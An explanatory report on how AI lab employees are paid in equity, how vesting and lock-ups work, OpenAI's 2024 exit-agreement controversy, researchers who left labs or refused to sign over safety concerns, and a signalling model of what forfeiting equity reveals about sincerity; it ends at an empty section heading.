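# Equity pledges by AI lab employees, and the conflict between safety and a lab's share price

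## What do AI lab employees own, and when can they lose it?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems pay their staff partly in shares. Some of those staff judge whether a new model is too dangerous to train further or release, so they own part of the company that sells the product they are judging. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors in the prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026).

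This is a conflict of interest, where a person's private gain may work against the duty or aim they are meant to serve. A few employees have responded with an equity pledge, which is a public commitment to forfeit, refuse or give away their equity. Equity means shares in the employer, or rights that turn into shares or their cash value, which the employee receives as part of their pay. Forfeiting equity means losing it or handing it back without payment. The cost of each of these acts depends on what the person owned that day, which can be much less than the headline figure.

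### Options, stock units and vesting

An employee may hold more than one form of equity. *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a guide for Anthropic staff by the wealth adviser Aspiriant, lists options, restricted stock units and plain shares.

An option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, normally the share's value on the day the option was granted. Someone with an option at $20 on a share that trades at $83 stands to make $63. If the share price then falls by half, to $41.50, the gain shrinks to $21.50, a loss of about two thirds. Options can therefore magnify movements in the share price, though the effect is negligible for an early employee whose option price is a few cents. A restricted stock unit is a company's promise to deliver one share at a later date, for which the employee pays nothing apart from tax.

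Employees almost never own an equity grant outright on the first day. Instead it vests, meaning they come to own it gradually, on a schedule that commonly runs for four years at technology firms. Employees who leave lose whatever has not vested. They normally keep what has vested, unless the contract gives the company a right to take it back. Many schedules begin with a cliff, a minimum time the employee must stay before any equity vests. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety after four months, said the cliff there is six months, so he left with nothing vested, Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

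Employees who leave with vested options usually have to buy the shares within a set period, often about three months, or lose the options. At a private company, they may have to pay a large sum, and perhaps tax as well, for shares that nobody is offering to buy yet.

### A worked example

For example, a $2 million grant might vest evenly over four years, with a six-month cliff. That is $500,000 a year, or just under $42,000 a month, assuming for now that the share price does not move.

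| The employee leaves after | Keeps | Forfeits, because it has not vested |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | nothing | $2 million |
| 6 months | $250,000 | $1.75 million |
| 24 months | $1 million | $1 million |
| 48 months | $2 million | nothing |

News stories use the figures in the right-hand column, which combine pay for work already done with pay for future work. Someone who leaves at month four has done a twelfth of the work for which the company promised the grant, worth about $167,000, and gets no equity for it. Staying two more months would have brought in $250,000, so those months are unusually well paid and leaving just before the cliff is a real sacrifice. The other $1.75 million was pay for three and a half years of work that the person will not now do. They will presumably do other work in those years, and may be paid well for it.

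An employee who leaves at month 24 keeps the $1 million that has vested and forfeits the other $1 million. If a new employer offers an equally good package, leaving costs the employee nothing. Giving back the vested half would still cost them $1 million they already own.

A company typically fixes the number of shares in a grant at the start, so the grant's value changes with the share price. Suppose the price has quadrupled by month 24. The unvested half of the grant is now worth $4 million for two more years of work. A new employer who matches the original offer would pay $1 million in equity for the same two years, so leaving costs $3 million. People in the industry call this "golden handcuffs", and at a fast-growing lab it can easily outweigh every other consideration.

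A quadrupling is plausible. Anthropic was planning a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $350 billion in February 2026, according to reports cited by the finance site Caproasia. By late May the company had raised money at $965 billion, and in November it listed at about $1.5 trillion. The value of each share rose by a smaller percentage than the company's valuation because the company issued new shares along the way. Even so, by the end of the year, the grant of an employee who joined that winter would have been worth several times the figure in the offer letter.

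### Turning shares into money

Employees may also be unable to sell the shares they own. A private company's shares have no public market, and the company usually restricts private sales. Employees mostly wait for a tender offer, an arranged sale in which they can sell some of their shares to chosen investors or back to the company. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. Until then, an employee can own valuable shares and still live on a salary. The February sale at Anthropic was to be a tender offer.

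A listing, or initial public offering (IPO), lets the public trade a company's shares, but insiders generally have to wait to sell theirs. Under a lock-up, they agree not to sell for some months after the listing, so that heavy selling does not push down the price. Employees keep their shares during this period but cannot sell them as the price changes each day, so any effect of a product delay on the share price would apply to their full holding.

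Some employees plan to give their shares to charity, and many use a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The donor permanently gives up ownership of the shares, takes the tax deduction that year, and later recommends which causes should get the money. The law doesn't set a minimum amount that the fund must pay out each year. Employees still own any shares they have promised to charity but not yet donated.

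### Anthropic

The best figures available are for Anthropic, because a listed company has to publish them. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the price was above the marketed range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

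That valuation is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that do not exist yet but may be issued through options and stock units. At $83 each, the 13.4 billion existing shares are worth about $1.1 trillion. News reports mix the two counts. Nolan put the company at $1.76 trillion after its first day and closer to $1 trillion nine days later, a far steeper fall than the share price's.

The price has still swung widely. The shares first traded at $111.50 and ended their first day at $97.17. By 24 November they had closed at $81.91, below the offer price, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). The German market report *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) says they then jumped 46 percent in five days and stood at $121 on 3 December. On the morning of 4 December they touched a record $124.17 and fell back to $114.44 within minutes, the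 Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 reported in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). At that latest price, the company is worth about $1.5 trillion on existing shares and $2.1 trillion fully diluted.

Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined equity of roughly 5,300 Anthropic employees at $232 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), using counts from the final prospectus, lists 1.77 billion shares under options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units. Together these make up around a sixth of the fully diluted company. Divided evenly, they would be worth $43.9 million per employee at the offer price.

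Early employees pull that average far above a typical holding, because they received options when the company was worth a tiny fraction of its current value. The figure also doesn't subtract tax or the price employees must pay to exercise their options, and it includes unvested equity that some of them will forfeit. It leaves out shares that employees already own outright, which would raise it. It is more useful as a measure of exposure to the share price. Each $1 change in the share price changes the total value of this equity by $2.8 billion, or about $530,000 per employee on average. The drop on the morning of 4 December reduced that total by about $27 billion.

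The average is also not a yearly wage. A typical researcher's yearly pay, and how much of it is equity, are harder to determine, partly because both change with the share price. Suppose the employee in the worked example also has a cash salary of $400,000 (an invented but plausible figure). At the share price on the day of the grant, equity makes up 56 percent of yearly pay. If the shares quadruple, it makes up 83 percent, even without a raise or a new agreement.

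Most of Anthropic's holders accepted a lock-up of up to 180 days from 18 November. It runs to the middle of May 2027 but could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. Canelakes cited an Associated Press report that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. Some shares can be sold earlier. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), current and former staff and consultants, officers, and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Another 303 million shares are released on 15 December, a similar number on 5 January, and 353 million each on 19 January and 2 February. A further 1.7 billion follow the annual results. These later releases are drawn from the roughly 15.5 billion shares under lock-up, which include those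 of outside investors.

The seven founders must wait longer to sell their remaining shares, up to 365 days, though some may be released after about 180 days. Each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, for about $280 million, at a price set before public trading began. The Associated Press valued 80 percent of the founders' equity, the part they have said they will give away, at $112 billion, which implies total holdings of about $20 billion each. On those numbers, they sold between one and two percent of their equity and remain exposed to the share price on the rest.

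### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. In June 2026 it said that it had filed confidential paperwork for a listing but that "it may be a while", because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the date to 2027 and spoke of an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) linked the delay to fears about AI that had spread in the days before. The valuation given at the time of the filing, $852 billion, dated from March (ABC News, *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO*, 2026). It predates most of the rise in Anthropic's value and may well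 be out of date.

Until OpenAI lists, its employees' equity has no daily market price. It is valued at whatever investors last agreed to pay, and employees can turn it into cash only when the company arranges a sale. Postponing the listing makes them wait longer to sell freely, so if safety worries did influence Altman's decision, every employee with shares bore a small part of the burden of that caution.

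The legal form of the two companies does little to change this. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profit, and a nonprofit still formally controls OpenAI. Those arrangements bind the people who run the companies, but an engineer who holds shares still gains when the price rises, as at any other company.

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, and its researchers receive stock units in Google's parent, Alphabet, whose shares have traded publicly since 2004. Once a unit vests, its owner can sell it without waiting for a tender offer or a listing, except when insider-trading rules forbid it. A researcher's own work also has less effect on the share price. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising and also has a large cloud business, so a delay to one AI model would probably move its shares much less than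 the same delay would move Anthropic's. This weakens the incentive to protect the share price but doesn't remove it, since investors now price Alphabet partly on its prospects in AI. A DeepMind employee who wants to avoid that incentive can sell the units as they vest and buy something else. Most people at Anthropic won't be able to do this with their main holding until the spring, and people at OpenAI depend on the company to offer them the chance to sell.

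### Why companies pay in shares

Start-ups have long paid employees in shares for three reasons. They have little cash, so they offer shares in place of salaries they cannot afford. Shares that vest over time give employees a reason to stay. And employees who own part of the company should care whether it succeeds.

The first of these mostly no longer applies at labs of this size. If Anthropic gave each of its 5,300 employees the $500,000 a year of the worked example in cash, it would spend about $2.7 billion, less than 3 percent of what the share sale brought in. The labs could afford this, although, as O'Brien pointed out, they have been losing money because of the enormous cost of computing, and cash paid to staff can't be spent on chips. But they could not offer enough cash to match the growth in their shares. The existing pool of employee equity is worth about two and a half times the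 proceeds of the share sale, and no salary offer competes with the hope of another such rise. So a lab that paid only in cash would probably lose candidates to one that paid in shares, even if the two offers were worth the same on the day of signing.

Unvested equity gives employees as strong a reason to stay as it ever did, and perhaps a stronger one, because a rising share price can lift a grant's value far above what a rival would offer for the same years of work. But after a listing, long-serving staff can afford to leave once they are free to sell their vested shares.

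The third reason, to give employees an incentive, is awkward because it applies to so few of them. Each person's effort visibly affects the value of the shares in a company of ten people but hardly does in one of 5,000, so an ordinary engineer at the larger company has little rational reason to work harder because of the share price. The exceptions are the leadership, who can move the price, and perhaps risk evaluators, the employees whose findings help decide whether a model is safe to train or release. Investors would notice if such a finding held back a major model for three months. Shares are therefore most likely to work as an incentive on the few employees whose jobs may require them to do something shareholders will not like.

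## Who has given up equity over safety, or said they would?

Anyone who leaves a lab before their grant has fully vested forfeits the unvested part, whether they resign over safety concerns or for any other reason. A few people have risked more than their unvested equity, or have left when leaving was unusually expensive.

Two former OpenAI employees have said they refused to sign papers that their equity depended on. One Anthropic researcher resigned two months before his first shares would have vested. More people have left over safety without saying what happened to their shares. Two people at Anthropic have publicly discussed giving theirs up but decided against it, at least for now. There is no public case of anyone handing back vested equity that their company would have let them keep.

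### The exit papers at OpenAI

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing equity that had already vested. The company gave them a letter confirming their resignation and a contract called a general release (OpenAI, 2024). In the letter, OpenAI told anyone with vested units to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Units, OpenAI's version of shares at the time, were rights to part of the company's future profits, and employees could sell them only when the company arranged a tender offer.

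A release is usually a promise not to sue, and companies often pay departing employees extra to sign one. OpenAI's employees had accepted the requirement to sign a release in their joining paperwork, and they had little reason to expect an unusual one. The contract they received on leaving was much broader. Under it, they gave up nearly every claim against the company that they legally could, including claims about retaliation and whistleblowing, and agreed to settle disputes in private arbitration.

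They also signed a non-disparagement agreement, promising not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. They promised to keep the terms of the contract secret "now and forever" from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and close family. A former employee was liable if their spouse disclosed the terms.

The promise not to criticise had no end date, so it would have lasted for life. It made exceptions for giving information to a state or federal agency, obeying a court order, and using the rights that American labour law gives workers to act together. A former employee who believed that OpenAI was about to release a dangerous model could have gone to the government, but criticising the company in a newspaper would have put their equity at risk.

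OpenAI offered departing employees nothing for signing except the right to keep the units they had already earned. Even then, if the company later proved that someone had broken the agreement, it could take back the units and recover its legal costs.

The news site Vox made OpenAI's arrangement public on 17 May 2024. Its reporter, Kelsey Piper, wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would break it, in a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. She thought the equity a departing employee could lose was "likely worth millions of dollars". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019, and the secrecy clause helps explain why the arrangement stayed out of the news for so long.

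### OpenAI's reversal

Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 22 May he and other executives answered questions about it at a staff meeting.

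The same day, Vox published more of the paperwork, which made the apology harder to accept. Kwon had signed the exit letter, and on 10 April 2023 Altman had signed the founding documents of the company that held the employees' units. Those documents let OpenAI cancel the vested units of anyone who did not sign a release, and decide who could take part in a tender offer.

Vox also reported that in two cases OpenAI gave departing employees seven days to sign the contract and resisted when they asked for more time to find a lawyer. One man refused the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped warning him that it could cancel his units and told him instead that he could not sell them in any future tender offer unless he signed. He would have kept the units but been unable to turn them into money. Altman could therefore truthfully say that OpenAI had never clawed back any equity, even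 though it had used the threat of losing equity to get people to sign.

On 23 May OpenAI told its former employees that, whether or not they had signed, it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the non-disparagement promises they had already made, except for those who had negotiated an agreement in which OpenAI also promised not to criticise them.

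OpenAI was at first less clear about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. That is weaker than a promise, and for someone who holds units in a private company, being able to sell them matters nearly as much as not having them cancelled.

People still disagree about what Altman knew. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused him in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit agreements and his part in them. The declaration accompanied a brief by twelve former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov had since moved to Anthropic, a direct competitor, so his account calls for some caution. Altman's signature is stronger evidence than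 Markov's view of his character, but it proves only that Altman had every opportunity to know, since chief executives do sign documents they haven't read.

### Daniel Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked in its governance division. He quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He did not sign the release. He explained that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he did not yet know what he would want to say.

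Kokotajlo told the New York Times that June that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million. In an earlier online discussion, he had said that it was hard to value but was probably at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He confirmed to a reader that this net worth included the equity. If $1.7 million was 85 percent of the total, the family had about $300,000 in other assets.

By refusing to sign another agreement, Kokotajlo kept the right to give his opinion of OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from disclosing its secrets. In June 2024 he helped to organise a group of current and former employees who wanted more freedom to warn the public, and he told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, his only specific complaint in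 the Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that the agreements employees had signed might explain why the allegations were so thin.

Kokotajlo probably kept his equity, though people often say he gave it up, and he said so himself before the reversal. OpenAI's message of 23 May covered people who had not signed. If he left in mid-April, the 60 days had not run out by then, so the company may never have reached the point of cancelling his units. It is unclear what he has done with them since.

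If he still holds all his units, their value has probably grown a good deal. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion when he left and $852 billion by March 2026. Each unit will have gained less than the company as a whole, but $1.7 million of equity could easily have become several times as much. In April 2024 he had no way of knowing that he would keep any of it. OpenAI had told leavers in writing that they would lose their units if they didn't sign, and he acted on that basis.

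People who followed the case debated whether Kokotajlo would have done more good by signing and giving the $1.7 million to good causes than by keeping his freedom to criticise OpenAI. One reply was that anybody bound by a secret promise not to criticise a leading lab should be ruled out of leadership in AI safety, especially in policy work, which was the sort of work Kokotajlo might go on to do. He wrote that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. He now leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, and it's hard to see how he could do that job properly under a promise never to disparage OpenAI.

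One reader suggested that people who fund AI safety work should cover part of his loss, so that the next person would find it easier to refuse. Another thought the money would be better spent on a lawsuit, because a ruling that OpenAI could not take vested equity would protect every former employee, including those unknown to donors, and the company would not get to keep the forfeited units. OpenAI's reversal, within a week of the first article, achieved most of what such a lawsuit would have sought.

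### Other leavers who refused to sign

Leopold Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he too had turned down equity, worth close to $1 million, because he would have had to sign away his freedom to speak. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner says the information was harmless, and he believes the real cause was a memo criticising the company's cybersecurity, which he had shared with the board after a serious security incident.

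His case differs from Kokotajlo's because he had already lost his job, and not by choice. But his equity was at stake in the same way, and he gave the same reason for refusing. Nearly everything known about the episode comes from him. OpenAI's message of 23 May should have protected any units vested by the time he left, though he has given less detail about this than Kokotajlo did.

The man who hired a lawyer may be a third case, but Vox did not name him or say how his dispute ended. Cullen O'Keefe, who left OpenAI to become research director at the Institute for Law & AI, said publicly that he had no non-disparagement obligation to the company. He may have refused to sign, negotiated different terms, or never received the standard contract. Before the reversal, outsiders had no good way to check who had signed, because those who had could not say so. William Saunders, another member of the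 Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when people asked him why.

Refusals seem to have been rare even among people who worried about the technology. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that by August 2024 nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on long-term risks from AI had left within a few months. Some of them left after the reversal and never faced the choice. According to Vox, most of the former employees who did face it, across all roles, gave in and signed.

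### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon's case is different because nobody asked him to sign anything in exchange for equity he already owned. He announced his resignation from Anthropic on 7 September 2026, having left two months short of the six-month vesting cliff. He had worked for three years on how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Two days after the announcement, he told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

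He gave up the chance to earn equity that was not yet his, so the headline on that interview, that he had given up his equity, was inexact. He has not said how large the grant was, so any dollar figure for his loss is a guess.

If he had stayed two more months, he would have received the eighth of his grant that vests at six months, or $250,000 of the $2 million grant in the worked example. For those two months to bring in $1 million at the original price, he would have needed a grant of $8 million. Counting the whole grant would give a figure in the millions, but that includes equity he could have earned only by staying longer.

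The $250,000 doesn't account for the rise in Anthropic's shares. Coxon joined in about May 2026, and his first shares would have vested in early November, about two weeks before the listing. At the offer price, the $250,000 would have grown to somewhat under $400,000 if his grant used the price from the late May funding round, or to nearly $1 million if it used February's much lower price. Assuming a $2 million grant, the two months could therefore have cost him between a few hundred thousand dollars and about $1 million. He hasn't disclosed the grant's actual size or the price it used. He would also have had to hold most of the shares through the lock-up without knowing what they would be worth when he could sell them.

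Still, few people would turn down even the lower figure for eight weeks of work. Coxon could have stayed until early November, collected his first shares, and then published the same statement.

He still holds equity from his years at OpenAI. It may well be worth more than the Anthropic shares he gave up, depending on how much OpenAI granted him. He would probably lose money if his warnings slowed the whole industry. He might gain if they hurt only Anthropic, but he criticised both companies. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was concerned about what the pressure to race would lead to.

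At OpenAI he could not have lost a grant this way. The company cut the minimum time employees must work before any equity vests from twelve months to six in April 2025, and told staff that December that it was removing the requirement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, said the change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks. Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer. Without a minimum, someone who left after four months would keep the equity for those months. OpenAI seems to have been thinking about recruitment, but new employees who are alarmed by what they find now also give up less equity by leaving.

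Two of Coxon's colleagues supported him publicly without leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work (research on making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, Nolan reported. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, concern is greatest among people who probably own far more equity than Coxon stood to receive. Many of them evidently think they can do more good by staying, so their staying is not evidence that they doubt the danger.

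### People who took the equity and said they might give it up

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, where he wrote long reports on how AI systems might seek power or deceive the people training them. On 3 November 2025, he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. A reader named Adam pressed him on his equity, and Carlsmith gave a long answer.

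He agreed that the conflict of interest was real. Employees with shares lose money if their company puts safety first, and they could lose a great deal from a decision such as dropping out of the race. He thought refusing the equity would do much to solve this, and would also let outsiders see that he did not have this particular bias. But the sum was, he wrote, "enough that I don't turn it down casually". He could give much of it away, and he also listed things he wanted for himself, including security, the freedom to choose or fund his own projects, help for his family and perhaps money to raise children.

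He planned to accept the equity "for now" and keep thinking. He said he might later decide to give it up, sell it or find some more complicated arrangement if his view of the costs and benefits, his role or influence, or the situation with AI changed.

Carlsmith promised only to reconsider whether to keep his shares, though this could easily be retold as a promise to give them up if things get bad. He named no event that would oblige him to act and no amount that he would give up, so he could keep his word by reconsidering every year and keeping the shares each time. His answer was still unusually frank, since most people in his position have said nothing about their equity and he admitted to wanting the money partly for himself.

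Carlsmith's decision has become harder since he described it. If his grant had the six-month cliff that Coxon described, his first shares would have vested in about May 2026. Anthropic's shares have also risen several-fold since early 2026, so giving up a grant from November 2025 would now cost him far more than declining it would have at the start. Any employee who waits to decide faces the same problem if the company does well. Their influence and the reasons for giving up the shares may grow, but so does the financial cost of giving them up. Once the lock-up ends, Carlsmith could instead sell his vested shares, which would remove much of the conflict and let him keep the money.

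Another Anthropic employee wrote in an online discussion of the same question that they had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of their equity to charity, the most that Anthropic would match, and expected to give away most of the rest. They had thought "somewhat seriously" about going further, either by finding a way never to take possession of the equity or by irrevocably committing all of it to charity, but did neither.

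This person did not think that refusing the equity would have changed their decisions much. Refusing appealed to them because outsiders could see that at least one employee was free of this bias, "in case that was useful when things got crazy". A reader replied that refusing mattered more for Carlsmith, who seemed more likely to end up in a role where the public would need to trust his judgement.

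The cleanest way to avoid the conflict is to refuse equity at the start, but no employee of a frontier lab is known to have publicly done so over safety. Altman is the best-known person at a lab who has no stake in it. He told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. He has attributed this to the company's former requirement that most of its directors have no financial interest in it, so his lack of equity is little evidence of his views on risk.

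### People who left without mentioning their shares

Most people who resign over safety say nothing about money. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 for METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. He did not mention his equity in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He wrote that humanity might not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person, and that competition pushes every lab to spend too little on safety. He wanted outsiders to see what was happening inside the companies.

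Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page letter. He wrote of "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI and of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, which she wrote in the New York Times could give the company strong reasons to break its own rules. She was worried about financial incentives, but more for their effect on users' private conversations than for any risk of catastrophe. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. None of the three is known to have given up equity beyond whatever they lost by leaving.

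That automatic loss could be large, like the $4 million in the earlier example of an employee who leaves halfway through a grant after the share price has quadrupled. A researcher who left quietly after two years may have given up more money than Coxon did, or may have had nothing left to vest. Mills assumed that researchers who had resigned from Google and elsewhere after years of work had already received their stock. That is probably right for their first grants, but companies often give new grants to people they want to keep.

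The public knows about Coxon's lost grant because he told a reporter, and about Kokotajlo's because a stranger asked him online. Employees who leave don't have to disclose equity they gave up. The short list of people who have given up equity over safety therefore includes only those who talked about it, and others could have given up more without saying so.

Someone who leaves a lab for an organisation that evaluates labs, as Benton did, still has a conflict of interest if they own vested shares in their old employer. Those shares may matter more than the ones they lost. In his public account of the move, Benton does not say whether he holds any Anthropic shares.

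### Has anyone promised to give up equity on a condition?

Carlsmith's statement is the closest thing so far to a conditional pledge, which is a promise to act only if a stated condition is met. For example, an employee could promise to forfeit all their vested shares if their company trained a model above some agreed level of ability without first letting outsiders test it. No current employee or group of employees at a frontier lab is publicly known to have made such a promise about their equity, though some may have done so privately.

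Lab employees have been willing to act together in other ways. More than 1,300 of them signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow down the automated development of AI, Nolan reported. Signing may have carried some risk at work, but it didn't require anyone to give up shares. When Coxon appealed to other researchers in September, he asked them to consider calling "for different conditions" and did not propose that they pledge their equity. A promise to stop work under certain conditions would also differ from an equity pledge, since a person could stop work and keep their vested shares.

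Part of the reason may be that forfeiting shares is a strange way to protest against a company. Forfeited equity goes back to the company, so every remaining share becomes a slightly larger part of the business, and the other shareholders gain at the protester's expense. An employee who thinks the lab is behaving recklessly might reasonably prefer to keep the shares and give the proceeds to people trying to restrain it. This objection applies less to Kokotajlo, who had to risk his units to stay free to speak, than it would to someone who simply handed theirs back.

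A conditional pledge is also hard to write. Someone other than the employee would have to be able to tell whether the condition had been met, or the employee could always decide that it had not. The employee would also need to say how much they would give up and when. At Anthropic, the lock-up may keep many employees from handing over most of their shares before the spring.

| Type | Who | What was at stake | What they lost | What is not known |
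|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to sign | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Vested units worth roughly $1.7 million, about 85 percent of his family's wealth | Probably nothing, because OpenAI withdrew the threat | What he has done with the units since |
| Refused to sign | Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, April 2024 | Close to $1 million, by his account | Unclear | How much had vested, and whether he kept it after the reversal |
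| Left before vesting | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | His whole Anthropic grant, of which about an eighth was two months away | The whole grant; he kept his OpenAI equity | The size of the grant |
| Conditional statement | Joe Carlsmith, Anthropic, November 2025 | His Anthropic grant | Nothing that he has announced | What would lead him to give it up |
| Declined equity | No public case over safety; one Anthropic employee considered it | That employee's full holding | Nothing through refusal; they pledged half to charity | Whether anyone has declined equity privately |

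## What does giving up equity prove?

Kokotajlo and Coxon warned that AI could end in catastrophe, and so have many people who kept all their shares. Anyone can issue a warning for free, so it seems natural to give more weight to someone who was ready to lose money over it. How much more weight depends on whether someone who didn't believe the warning would have done the same.

### Spence's signalling model

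A standard economic model for this question comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which describes an employer who cannot tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them but can see how much education each has. In its example, a poor worker is worth 1 to the employer and a good worker is worth 2. Education does not make either worker better at the job. Reaching education level y costs a poor worker y in money and effort, and a good worker half as much.

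Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. A poor worker who studies that long ends up with 2 − y*, which is worse than 1 if y* is more than 1. A good worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is better than 1 if y* is less than 2. So only good workers will meet a requirement between 1 and 2. At 1.5, for example, studying would leave a poor worker with 0.5 and a good worker with 1.25. If education were equally hard for both groups, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

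Education in this example is a costly signal, an act that is informative because it would not be worth its cost to someone who lacked the quality it shows. Forfeiting equity can work in the same way, with one change. An employee who forfeits $1 million loses the same sum whether or not they mean what they say. The difference between sincere and insincere people is in how much they value credibility, so forfeiting separates them only if

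value of credibility to an insincere person < cost of forfeiting < value of credibility to a sincere person.

Suppose an insincere employee could expect attention and job offers worth $500,000 from a credible warning. A sincere employee thinks a credible warning might help prevent a disaster, and would pay up to $3 million for that chance. Forfeiting $1 million would then be worthwhile only for the sincere employee. Both would forfeit $300,000, but neither would forfeit $4 million.

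In the model, giving up $2.5 million proves no more than giving up $600,000, because both amounts fall inside the range. Spence made the same point about education, where raising the requirement within the range puts a greater burden on good workers without giving the employer new information. In practice, listeners don't know what an insincere person stands to gain, so a bigger sacrifice does rule out more of the possible selfish motives.

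Giving up shares of the same value may also be a bigger sacrifice for some people than for others. Someone who really expects AI to kill everyone within ten years has less use for shares they would spend in old age, so forfeiting them is easier. But a person with the same sincere belief might have planned to give the money to AI safety work, and would then be giving up something they care about a great deal. Such people may reasonably keep their shares, which is one reason not to infer much from a decision to keep them.

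### How far should forfeiting change a listener's mind?

Real people vary too much for the inequality to separate sincere employees from insincere ones perfectly. Some sincere employees have children to support, and some insincere ones are reckless or badly want to be famous. A more realistic approach is to estimate how likely each kind of employee is to forfeit equity.

In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 lab employees who have publicly warned about AI are sincere. Each sincere employee has a 10 percent chance of forfeiting equity, and each insincere one has a 1 percent chance. On average, 50 sincere employees and 5 insincere ones forfeit. Since 50 of those 55 are sincere, learning that someone has forfeited should raise a listener's estimate of their sincerity from 50 percent to about 91 percent.

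The other 945 people keep their equity, and 450 of them, or about 48 percent, are sincere. That is close to the starting percentage because 90 percent of sincere people also keep their equity. Forfeiting equity is therefore strong evidence of sincerity, while keeping it is very weak evidence of insincerity. For instance, it would be a mistake to dismiss Hubinger's estimate of the risk on the grounds that he is still at Anthropic and may own a lot of its equity.

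The 91 percent estimate depends mainly on sincere people being ten times as likely to forfeit as insincere people. If 5 percent of insincere people would forfeit, sincere people would be only twice as likely to do so, and the estimate would be only 67 percent. The estimate also depends on the starting point. A sceptic who thinks that just one in ten of these employees is sincere should put the chance at about 53 percent for an employee who has forfeited, and can reasonably remain doubtful.

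Nobody knows the true ratio, and it will be hard to learn. The employer in Spence's model hires many people, finds out how good each of them is, and corrects any mistaken beliefs about education. The public has seen only a handful of people risk equity over safety concerns, and can't find out afterwards what their motives were.

### Sincerity and accuracy

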